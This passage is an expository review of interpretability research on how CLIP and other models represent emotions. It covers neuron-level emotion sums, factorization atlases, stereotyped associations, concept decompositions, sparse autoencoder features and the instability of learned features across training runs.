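A full attribution vector has too many entries to read, and many have little to do with emotion. Goh and colleagues shortened the vectors in several steps.

The researchers first put each word from the feeling wheel into three templates: "i am feeling {emotion}", "Me feeling {emotion} on my face" and "a photo of me with a {emotion} expression on my face". The text encoder and the matrix $W$ turned each sentence into an attribution vector, so every emotion word had three vectors, each labelled with that word.

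They then trained a sparse logistic regression to predict the word from the vector. In its standard form, the regression learns a list of coefficients $\beta_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each word $c$, and calculates

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{e^{\beta_c \cdot a + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta_{c'} \cdot a + b_{c'}}}$$

Researchers usually make such a regression sparse by adding a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a nonzero coefficient for "jealous" are those that best distinguish its attribution vectors from the other words'. Neurons that respond to selfies in general should mostly drop out, because the templates make them appear in every word's vectors.

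Next, the researchers manually removed the neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of letters). These neurons probably appear because "I feel jealous" is also a good caption for a picture of the word "jealous", so detecting some of its letters raises the score.

Finally, they checked the result in the real network, with its attention pooling. For each published sum, they ran CLIP's image network on a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in the last layer, and confirmed that the logit for the emotion word went up.

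### The published sums and the neurons they share

Several of the resulting sums are easy to understand:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- interested = question mark + heart
- inquisitive = question mark + shock
- surprised = celebration + shock

The sums for jealousy and boredom differ only in what accompanies the grumpy face. The minus sign in "intimate" means that signs of sickness make the word a weaker match, perhaps because a soft smile and a heart would also suit a get-well card. The celebration neuron in "surprised" may come from surprise parties. If so, the sum reflects how people use the word in captions more than the feeling itself.

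Some emotion words use neurons for objects or periods. "Powerful" uses a lightning neuron, "creative" a painting neuron and "let down" a neuron for destruction. "Embarrassed" uses a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text encoder associates those years with embarrassment.

Several neurons appear in more than one word.

| Neuron | Emotion words it supports |
|---|---|
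| Grumpy | bored, jealous |
| Heart | interested, intimate |
| Shock | inquisitive, surprised |
| Question mark | curious, inquisitive, interested |
| Mental illness | anxious, mad, stressed |

The same neurons recur across several emotion words, which is fairly good evidence that CLIP reuses neurons across emotions. The regression could use any neuron in the layer, and it tends to select neurons specific to one word because those are best at telling words apart, so the recurring neurons were selected despite this bias. Their meanings also fit the words they are used for. A question mark suits curiosity, interest and inquisitiveness in much the same way, and Goh and colleagues describe the mental illness neuron as separating "healthy" from "unhealthy" versions of an emotion.

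The sums also lead to testable predictions. The score depends on how active the success neuron is, not on whether a trophy or a printed word activated it. If the success neuron responds to writing as the happiness neuron does, a sign with the word "success" next to a grumpy face should make CLIP more likely to choose "jealous". Written words can also change how CLIP classifies objects. When Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" over ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP classified 95.4% of them as waste containers.

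### The emotion atlas

Goh and colleagues also looked for patterns across all the emotion words at once, using non-negative matrix factorization. The method starts with a table $M$ that has a row for each word and a column for each neuron, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

$$M \approx HF, \qquad H \ge 0,\; F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ is a factor, a pattern of weights over the neurons. Each row of $H$ lists how much of each factor a word contains. No number in either table can be negative, so the method represents each word as a sum of factors that cannot cancel one another.

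As an invented example, suppose there are only three neurons, for smiles, hearts and grumpy faces, and two factors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The word "loved" might be one unit of the first factor, which gives the weights (2, 1, 0). "Bittersweet" might be half a unit of the first and one unit of the second, which gives (1, 0.5, 1). An algorithm adjusts the table of factors and the table of each word's units until their product is as close as possible to the real weights. Standard versions require non-negative weights, so they cannot represent the "− sick" in "intimate" directly.

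The researchers gave each factor a colour and coloured a map of the emotion words, which they call an atlas, according to each word's mixture of factors. With two factors, the map roughly reproduced valence and arousal. With seven, it came close to a well-known list of emotion families: happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry. The only difference was that an affection-related family replaced "disgusted".

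The affection family contains "valued" and "loving" but also "lonely" and "insignificant". These words have opposite valence, but all concern a person's relationships with others. This factor therefore seems to group words by topic, as word embeddings often do, rather than by how pleasant the feeling is.

The resemblance to psychology is weaker evidence than it looks. The feeling wheel already groups its words, so it isn't surprising that a method for finding groups recovers something similar. More importantly, each attribution vector is the text vector multiplied by $W$, so words with similar text vectors will usually have similar attribution vectors. The atlas may therefore mostly show what the text encoder learned about English. Running the same factorization on the text vectors alone would show how much the image neurons add.

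### Stereotypes among the ingredients

Some of the sums contain neurons for groups of people. "Accepted" uses an LGBT neuron, "confident" an overweight neuron and "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues think CLIP relies on spurious correlations when it matches captions to expressions of emotion.

If the weights are right, a photograph that activates the Asian-culture neuron gets a higher score for "I feel pressured" even when the face shows no sign of pressure. A company that used CLIP to tag people's moods could then give different tags to two people with the same expression.

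The sums do not show how large this effect is, and the regression may exaggerate it. If the Asian-culture neuron had a modest weight for "pressured" and almost none for any other emotion, it would distinguish "pressured" from the rest very well. The regression might then select it over a stress neuron that has a larger weight but contributes to a dozen words. To measure the bias, researchers would need to compare scores for photographs of different people with matched expressions.

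*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) reports similar associations from a later method, which describes pictures as sums of word concepts. For the "woman" class of the image dataset CIFAR100, the ten most common concepts included "swimwear" and "bra". This reflects the photographs, since at least 70 of the 600 show women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. But for ImageNet's "kimono" class, one of the top concepts was "doll", although all the pictures show real people. That association must come from CLIP or from the captions it was trained on. The stereotypes in the emotion sums are more like the "doll" association, because they were produced without showing CLIP any pictures.

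Researchers can remove some associations once they find them. When Bhalla and colleagues set the concepts for glasses to zero in pictures of celebrities, CLIP's accuracy fell from 88% to 69% at detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% at classifying gender. A similar edit could test how much the Asian-culture neuron matters for "pressured".

### Distinguishing a word is different from building it

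The main weakness of the published sums is that the regression selects neurons that tell emotion words apart, which may not be the neurons that contribute most to a word.

A second word in the invented example shows why. Suppose "proud" has weights of 0.9 on success, −0.5 on grumpy and 0.2 on heart. Success has the largest weight for both words, so by any ordinary standard it is part of both. But it adds the same amount to each score, so it can't help distinguish them. Subtracting one attribution vector from the other leaves (0, 1.3, −0.1), so the grumpy neuron accounts for nearly all of the difference. A sparse regression trained on just these two words would keep "grumpy" and drop "success".

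The same thing can happen with the real wheel. If a neuron for human faces supports every emotion word equally, it will be missing from all the sums. If two neurons both detect grumpy faces, a sparse regression will often keep only one. Adding a word to the list can also change the sums for the other words, even though CLIP itself hasn't changed.

The regression also has far fewer examples than neurons. Each word has three attribution vectors, so a list of 100 words would give 300 vectors with about 2,560 entries each. With so few examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the words perfectly in many different ways, and the sparsity penalty determines which solution the regression returns. Separating the words successfully would therefore be weak evidence that "success + grumpy" is the best description of "jealous" rather than one of several equally good ones.

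Cleaning the sums by hand makes them easier to read, but it also removes something that CLIP uses. If letter detectors help match "jealous" with pictures, they are part of how the network scores the word, even though they have nothing to do with jealousy. Spelling and meaning are evidently mixed together in this layer. When Goh and colleagues fed CLIP pictures of written words, "king" − "man" + "woman" gave "queen" in some cases if they masked the neurons that respond to spelling.

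The check on a blank image is valuable because it uses the real network, but it tests only the top neuron of each sum, not the combination. It also measures only whether the logit for the chosen word goes up. Raising the grumpy neuron should increase the scores for both "bored" and "jealous", so a stronger test would raise "success" and "grumpy" together and check whether "jealous" overtakes "bored", "proud" and "angry". Researchers could also set either neuron to zero on photographs that CLIP already matches with jealousy. Goh and colleagues measured how accurately a few neurons per class can classify ImageNet photographs, but they give no comparable figure for the emotion sums.

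Finally, these sums describe how CLIP matches pictures to captions, and they aren't evidence that human jealousy consists of two simpler feelings. Many psychologists would say that jealousy involves a rival and the fear of losing something, and neither appears in "success + grumpy". CLIP may have learned that this pair of cues is often enough to pick the right caption for a picture from the internet.

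### Reading CLIP's parts in words

Since 2023, several teams have developed more systematic ways to split CLIP's vectors. They have mostly applied these methods to objects and scenes, so their results don't directly test the emotion sums. But the results show how reliable such sums are, and whether they would look the same in the newer versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's final image vector into contributions from each layer, attention head and position in the picture. This is possible because a transformer's layers all add to the same residual stream, which makes the final vector a sum. Most of the direct contribution came from the attention heads in the last four layers. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP neurons with averages,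 one model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The neurons affect the final vector mainly by changing the input to later attention heads.

An algorithm called TextSpan then describes each head in words. It collects the head's outputs for many pictures and searches 3,498 short descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation. It removes that direction from the outputs and repeats the search. With 60 descriptions per head, the model still reached 72.8% accuracy.

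Some heads specialise in colours, shapes, counting or places. Emotional expressions look much less organised, and nothing here corresponds to the clear-cut grumpy neuron of RN50x4. The top five descriptions for one head include "Grumpy facial expression", but also "Intricate ceramic patterns" and a photograph taken in Bangkok. Another head's descriptions include a playful wink, joyful toddlers and a close-up of textured plastic. The list of descriptions may have contained too few emotions to reveal an emotion head, and the researchers note that some heads may only have a clear role together with others.

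In their 2024 study of the neurons themselves, Gandelsman and colleagues approximate the effect of neuron $n$ on picture $I$ as

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\, r_n + b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction in the space that pictures and texts share, $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the picture, and $b_n$ is the neuron's average effect. The dot product of $r_n$ with the vector for "I feel jealous" would then play the same role as an entry in an attribution vector. The researchers went the other way and wrote each $r_n$ as a sum of words. Where Goh and colleagues split a word into neurons, they split a neuron into words.

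A sum such as "success + grumpy" would be harder to interpret in a transformer, where neurons usually respond to several unrelated concepts. The "grumpy" neuron, for example, might also respond to yachts. Interpreting the sum would therefore also require separating the concepts within each neuron, which is what sparse autoencoders are for.

The 2024 work tested its decompositions on new pictures, a kind of test that the emotion sums lack. If one neuron supports both "dog" and some unrelated words, a picture containing those unrelated things might push CLIP toward "dog". The researchers picked such words from the decompositions, had an image generator draw them together with the correct object, and counted how often CLIP chose the wrong class. When the goal was to make CLIP confuse deer with dogs, an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures were misclassified, compared with 0.3 when the words came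 from random neurons. In four other tasks, the averages were between 5 and 8. These success rates are modest, but the decompositions clearly had some predictive power. A similar experiment for emotions could generate pictures of grumpy people near trophies and check whether CLIP labels them "jealous".

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, skips the neurons and splits the final image vector directly. Its vocabulary contains 10,000 common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from captions. Let $C$ be the table of their text vectors and $z$ the vector for a picture. SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that minimise

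$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The left-hand term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term keeps the list of words short, typically 5 to 20. CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts each group's average.

Bhalla and colleagues allow no negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no clear opposite. They found that even antonyms are not each other's negatives in CLIP. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly, but the words fitted human captions less well. The formula "intimate = soft smile + heart − sick" therefore calls for caution. Subtracting "sick" may describe the score correctly, but it is harder to interpret as an ingredient of "intimate".

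All of these sums depend on the assumption that CLIP adds concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures on one blank canvas and comparing the canvas's vector with the vectors of the separate pictures. On ImageNet, the best weighted sum of the separate vectors was close to an equal average, with weights of 0.48 and 0.45. Its cosine similarity to the canvas's vector was 0.76, so addition explains much of the result but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

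SpLiCE's reconstructions have a similar gap. They keep much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures, but their cosine similarity to the original vectors is often no higher than that of reconstructions built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part does not carry meaning. SpLiCE matches CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet when it uses 512 concepts per picture, but the original vector also has 512 dimensions, so the description is no longer sparse.

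One of SpLiCE's examples resembles the emotion sums. It describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which fits a black retriever with a poodle's coat. The breed's name is too long for a vocabulary of one- and two-word phrases, so SpLiCE has to build it from parts, just as the image network has to build jealousy without a jealousy neuron. This also makes it hard to use SpLiCE to confirm that jealousy has parts. If the vocabulary contains "jealous", SpLiCE will tend to use that one word because it favors short lists.

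Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues introduced GRACE, the newest of these methods, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (November 2026). They object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every picture, so it can use overlapping concepts for quite different scenes. GRACE instead learns one rule for all pictures. It is trained mainly to keep similar pictures similar and different ones apart, rather than to reproduce each vector exactly.

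The researchers tested this by predicting what kind of activity a video shows from its concept weights. The predictor needed about 633 concepts with SpLiCE and 28 with GRACE, but it was more accurate with SpLiCE. On ImageNet, accuracy was 48.0% with GRACE's reconstructions, 42.9% with SpLiCE's and 61.9% with the original CLIP vectors. GRACE's reconstructions matched CLIP's own predictions about 60% of the time. Even the best recent sums of concepts are therefore approximations, and two good methods can split the same input into different concepts, so it is risky to treat "success + grumpy" as the only correct answer for "jealous".

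### What a sum leaves out

Suppose one picture shows a grumpy champion holding a trophy, and another shows a grumpy runner-up watching a cheerful champion. Only the second is a good picture of jealousy. But if both activate the success and grumpy neurons equally, the sum gives them the same score, because it measures whether success and grumpiness are present, not who is successful and who is grumpy.

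Psychologists use the term "binding" for the ability to connect properties with the right objects, and CLIP is known to be bad at it. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied binding in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, using pictures and captions of two objects that differ in properties such as colour and shape. They tried to reconstruct CLIP's vector for each scene by adding up one vector per property, without recording which property belongs to which object. These sums explained up to 84% of the variation in the text vectors and 71% in the image vectors. Using one vector for each whole object, such as "red cube", raised the figures to 92% and 84%.

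CLIP's vectors contain some information about which properties go together. Uselis and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the property vectors from the scenes' image vectors. A classifier trained on the results identified only 5% of the properties, down from 94%, but still identified 85% of the objects.

CLIP doesn't seem to build its object vectors by a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its properties, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted vectors usually revealed the right properties, but for CLIP's image vectors they revealed the right objects less than 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that CLIP comes close to memorising each combination. Its image and text encoders may then represent unfamiliar combinations differently, which would explain why CLIP often fails to match a picture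 with the caption that assigns the colours correctly.

These were artificial scenes with simple shapes, so faces may not behave in exactly the same way. An earlier layer might contain a detector for one person glaring at another, and the last layer could pass that information on, but only through a separate neuron or pattern, because the sum of "success" and "grumpy" doesn't contain it.

Addition still has advantages. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on 10% of the possible combinations of properties and found that they did better on unseen combinations when the model's vectors were closer to a plain sum of parts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) constructed a concept for groups of birds by taking the direction for groups of dogs, subtracting the one for a single dog and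 adding the one for a bird. A network that represents grumpiness the same way everywhere should recognise it in an unfamiliar scene, even if it can't identify whose success caused it.

Networks of this kind can learn to bind well. Uselis and colleagues trained two-encoder models from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough variety in the training data, some identified unseen objects almost perfectly. These models' vectors fitted a formula that multiplies the parts as well as adding them. A product gives each combination its own vector, so it could separate a grumpy champion from a grumpy runner-up. When the researchers fitted the same formula to CLIP, it recovered the properties but almost none of the objects.

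## Splitting activations into learned features when neurons mix meanings

When a neuron supports several unrelated concepts, as is typical in transformer versions of CLIP, setting it to zero removes them all, so a change in the output could come from any of them. In that case, it makes sense to study directions in activation space instead of single neurons.

SpLiCE takes its directions from a list of words that researchers chose, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the layer's activations. The drawback is that the autoencoder is a second network that researchers have to train, and the directions it learns depend partly on how they train it.

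### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be the activations of a layer with $d$ units for one image or one token. The encoder converts them into a longer list $z$ of $n$ feature activations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern of activations that one feature responds to, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. The decoder then rebuilds the layer as a weighted sum of directions:

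$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a learned feature and has length one. Training minimizes

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalizes using many features. A common alternative drops the right-hand term and sets all but the $k$ largest activations for each input to zero.

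The earlier example with two neurons and three concepts shows why the penalty is necessary. Joy, bicycles and snow have the directions (−1, 0), (½, 0.87) and (½, −0.87). Suppose the autoencoder uses exactly these learned directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all constants set to zero. A prominent bicycle gives the layer the activations (1, 1.73). The encoder takes the dot product of these activations with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder then multiplies the bicycle direction by 2 and recovers the original activations, (1, 1.73).

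The code (1, 3, 1) would rebuild the layer equally well, because the three directions add up to zero, but it would indicate joy and snow in a picture that has neither. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for this code and 0.2 for the correct one, so training favours the correct one.

The encoder can still make mistakes. If joy is present at strength 2 and a bicycle at strength 1, the layer's activations are (−1.5, 0.87). The encoder then assigns 1.5 to joy and zero to the other two features, so its code omits the bicycle. The correct code, (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.9, but the encoder cannot compute it in a single step. Different encoder weights would fix this case but get other pairs wrong.

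Researchers choose the autoencoder's width $n$ and its sparsity, which they set with $\lambda$ or $k$. Both settings affect which concepts become features, and therefore how many parts researchers find in an emotion. If joy and bicycles always appeared together in the training data, a single feature would reconstruct both with half the penalty of two separate ones, so strong sparsity encourages merged features. A wider autoencoder has room to split a broad concept into narrower ones, but some of its features may never become active.

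### What autoencoders have found in CLIP

None of the recent autoencoder studies of CLIP isolates features for emotions. The closest result is in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), which found a feature for smiles in the final image vector of a transformer-based CLIP model.

Their autoencoder rebuilds each vector several times, first from its 64 strongest features and then from 128, 256 and so on, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors. The strongest features therefore have to capture the broad content of an image, while the others add detail. The reconstructions are nearly perfect, but the code isn't very sparse. About 83% of the 6,144 features are zero for a typical image, which leaves roughly 1,050 active, more than the 768 numbers in the original vector.

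To name the features, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each direction with CLIP's text vectors for common single words. They accepted a name only if the match was close, clearly better than the next-best word and unique to one feature. The smile feature is one of 140 that passed. Its top images show smiles, and its top captions include "portrait of a smiling boy" and one about a footballer who is "all smiles" after signing a contract. These strongest examples may not be typical. The 6,004 unnamed features may also include emotion features, since a feature for a smug grin might not match any single word.

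Researchers could also use this autoencoder to look for the features that make up the meaning of an emotion word. They could encode the text vector for "I feel jealous", see which features become active, and check whether the same features respond to pictures of jealousy.

Even a good name may not show exactly what a feature detects. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a "dog" feature might respond to a whole dog or only to fur. They take two crops of an image, shifted by one patch, and check whether the feature is active in the same places where the crops overlap. Features for local cues mostly are, while features that depend on the wider image tend to become active in different places. A smile feature might likewise detect teeth, but this test would require an autoencoder trained on image patches, because the one with the smile feature takes a single vector for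 the whole image.

Researchers can steer CLIP's output toward more concepts with learned features than with neurons. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised one feature at a time to a high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a large vocabulary. In a late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features had a strong effect concentrated on a few words. A "dragon" feature, for example, pushed nearly all the probability toward dragons. When they sampled a quarter of the layer's neurons and a quarter of its features, they could steer toward about 50 concepts with the neurons and about 550 with the features.

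Much of this advantage arises because the autoencoder had many more features than there were neurons, while a similar share of each was steerable. The measure also doesn't account for whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promoted both "carrot" and "organization" could score well. Joseph and colleagues improved CLIP's performance on three tasks, involving hair colour, backgrounds and misleading written words, by setting the relevant features to zero. Setting a smile feature to zero would test whether CLIP depends on it to match a face with "happy".

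An emotion feature should respond to both a face and a word. Earlier autoencoders trained on CLIP's shared space produced mostly features that responded only to images or only to text. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead built sparsity into CLIP's own training by widening the final output to 55,296 numbers and passing it through ReLU. Less than 1% of the numbers were then active for a typical input, and most features responded to both images and text.

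The sparse model classified images about as accurately as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, averaging 75.6% against 75.1%, but it was somewhat worse at finding the right image for a caption. The published features include "dog", "British" and "David Beckham". Because this is a new model, its features don't explain how the existing CLIP represents anything. The features' meanings can also change during training. The strongest words for the Beckham feature were first "goatee", then "Ryan Gosling" and later "David Beckham".

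In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tested whether features keep their meaning across images and text in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. In one layer, features scored 0.87 for having a single meaning in text but only 0.49 in images. They then added a penalty that encourages neighbouring, related image patches to use the same features. In another layer, this increased the proportion of features with matching explanations for images and text by 4.3%. They mention "happy" as an example of an abstract concept that depends on facial cues, but they don't test an emotion feature.

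### Emotion features in language models

The most detailed search for emotion features, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026), used only text. It studied six versions of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama, using autoencoders that other teams had already trained for every layer. The inputs were 9,870 short texts whose writers had labelled their own emotion. The researchers prompted each model for the emotion a text implied and took its answer to be whichever of Ekman's six emotion words it gave the highest probability.

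The researchers selected features in three steps, always at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to name the emotion.

- **Activation.** They discarded features that were active on fewer than 1% of the texts. For each emotion, they kept the 10% with the highest average activation.
- **Effect.** They set each remaining feature to zero and measured how much the score for the emotion's name changed.
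- **Selectivity.** They checked whether the feature's effect was concentrated on particular emotions or spread over all six.

If $w_e$ is a feature's effect on emotion $e$, its share of the total effect is

$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}$$

and the standard formula for normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_e p_e \log p_e$$

$H$ is 0 when a feature affects only one emotion and 1 when it affects all six equally. A feature with 80% of its effect on fear and 4% on each of the other five emotions would score 0.46. Shu and colleagues modelled the scores as two overlapping groups and kept the features in the lower-scoring group. They then zeroed the strongest features together, adding more to the set until the effect levelled off. This left an average of 251 features per model, or about 3.3 per emotion in each layer that had any.

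Fear relied on the fewest features, each with a strong effect. Disgust relied on more features with weaker effects, and it overlapped most with anger. Their average Jaccard index was 0.12, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Two sets of 14 features that share 3 would have this index. The disgust and anger features also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48.

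The index of 0.12, which suggests that the emotions are mostly separate, probably exaggerates their separation, because the selectivity step favours features specific to one emotion and could remove those that several emotions share. For example, a feature for unpleasantness that affected anger, disgust, fear and sadness equally would have an entropy of 0.77, so this step might well discard it.

Some emotions seem to contain distinct kinds. When the researchers grouped texts by which joy features they activated, in some models social joy separated from joy at an achievement or reward. Disgust sometimes split into physical revulsion and disgust at breaking social norms. Sadness did not divide cleanly, since most of its groups concerned loss. The researchers interpreted the groups by reading example texts, and the splits did not appear in every model.

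### What happens when the features change

Zeroing an emotion's features in one layer showed how much the model depended on them there. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing them in the earliest layer that had them changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while zeroing them in the final layers changed up to about 80%. Across the models, zeroing affected fear most and disgust least, as expected if disgust depends on many weak features.

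Shu and colleagues also patched the features from a text about one emotion into the model's run on a text about another. Fear features were the most effective at switching the model's answer to their own emotion, and disgust features were the least. Patching in the disgust features often made the model answer "anger", so they are not exclusive to disgust. The labels may explain part of this, because people who describe something disgusting are often angry about it.

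Another experiment tested whether features in successive layers form a chain. The researchers zeroed the features in one layer, restored the next group to its normal values and measured how much of the lost score returned. For example, if the score for fear fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 9, the recovery would be 75%. Actual recoveries were 73% to 105% for fear and 51% to 75% for disgust. Later features carry much of the signal, but a recovery above 100% suggests that they don't simply pass on what the previous group supplied.

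Steering gave mixed results. Amplifying the disgust features in a late layer raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and left the scores for most other emotions unchanged. Amplifying the surprise features made recognition worse for nearly every emotion, because these features are weakly active on many texts that aren't about surprise.

The researchers then learned a separate multiplier for each selected feature, which raised the average F1 across the six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70. The gain remained when they removed texts containing words that gave away the answer. Steering with ordinary emotion vectors helped less on these texts. Learned features can reveal more about an emotion than emotion vectors do, but they are not always better for controlling it. On the EmoEvent dataset, which the researchers had not used for training, emotion vectors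 did better than the learned features in five of the seven models and equally well in a sixth.

### A few features that make speech sound emotional

Speech makes it easier to see what an individual feature contributes, because researchers can measure the sound. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, studied IndexTTS2, in which a language model plans the speech and another component then produces the sound. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on one layer of the language model, allowing 32 to be active at each step. The training data came from 56,000 utterances combining 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotional styles, including neutral.

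The researchers scored features by comparing emotional and neutral versions of the same sentence in the same voice. A feature's score is the share of emotional sentences in which it is active minus the share of neutral ones. For anger, each of the top six features scored 1, meaning it was active in every angry sentence and in no neutral one.

Steering a single emotion-related feature upward raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the voice louder without significantly changing the duration. It also made the sound brighter, with more energy at high frequencies, while steering the feature downward made the sound less bright. The feature is closer to a component of an emotion than to a label for a whole one, although it still combines pitch, loudness and brightness.

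Du and colleagues then steered the top six features for an emotion together. Twenty listeners rated how well the speech conveyed the intended emotion on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.22 for the selected features, 3.10 for an ordinary emotion vector and 1.82 for six random features. The selected features clearly matter, but steering with them worked only slightly better than using the emotion vector. On an automatic measure of similarity to real angry speech, the selected and random features differed less, scoring 0.912 and 0.892.

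The score compares each emotion only with neutral speech, so a feature for loud, high-pitched speech could rank highly for both anger and happiness. Such a feature would be a good candidate for a reusable part, but researchers would have to compare its effects on several emotions to confirm this.

### Different training runs learn different features

The main objection to treating learned features as parts of a network is that another autoencoder may not find them. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that about 70% of features differed between seeds, even with the same model and data. If the joy features disappear when the seed changes, they may reflect the autoencoder's training more than the language model.

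Researchers often compare two runs by pairing up their features and counting the pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. The results depend heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 92% in an autoencoder with 512 features to 55% in one with 32,768. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

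*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) found that the features with the largest effects were less stable than features overall in five language models. The top 50 recurred in only 5% to 11% of comparisons between runs, while the rate for all features was 47% to 63%. The cause was one very large component of the activations, which each run divided among different features. Removing this component first raised the rate for the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5%. A list of features ranked by importance can therefore be misleading, but the problem is sometimes fixable.

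A matching direction doesn't guarantee a matching effect either, because two features can point the same way and be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, also published in November, tested the effect directly in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second of which resembles CLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another run and compared the two changes in the network's output. The match passed if

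$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta_{\text{match}} - \delta_{\text{feature}}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_{\text{feature}}\rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where $\delta$ is the change that each removal causes, and the sums run over a set of images. If the match's effect has the right direction but half the size, for example, it just passes.

| Network and layer | Features | Pairs that respond and point alike (of 2,560) | Pairs with nearly the same effect |
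|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

None of the pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the pairs that passed did not do so by chance. But in SigLIP, only 211 of 640 sampled features had a match that passed in all four other runs.

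### Replies to the instability objection

One reply is that the unstable features matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features nearly always returned while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments and punctuation, and the stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

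That is fairly encouraging for emotion features, which concern meaning more than spelling. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially, so features for common emotions are probably more stable than those for rare ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differ. Similarly, many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. For example, one run might divide the region that represents joy into social joy and joy at an achievement, while another divides the same region into quiet and excited joy.

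Li's results limit where this reply applies, at least for images. Li tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the other run. This almost never worked for pairs that did not match well individually. Sharing a region isn't enough if the features in the two runs become active on different inputs.

Other researchers are trying to make the autoencoders more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) suggests that part of the instability comes from poor sparse codes, as when the encoder missed the bicycle in the joy-and-bicycle example. Its method calculates a good sparse code for each input before updating the directions, and different runs then agree more closely in both vision and language models. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new autoencoder from those that recurred most often, with little loss in reconstruction quality.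 These methods make features more reproducible, but if joy and bicycles always appear together in the data, every run may still merge them into one feature.

### When a feature counts as part of an emotion

A feature reasonably counts as a constituent of an emotion if it appears in independent runs, removing it has a similar effect in each run, and its meaning stays the same when the width changes. To count as an ingredient, it should also contribute to other emotions. None of the emotion features described here has met all of these conditions.

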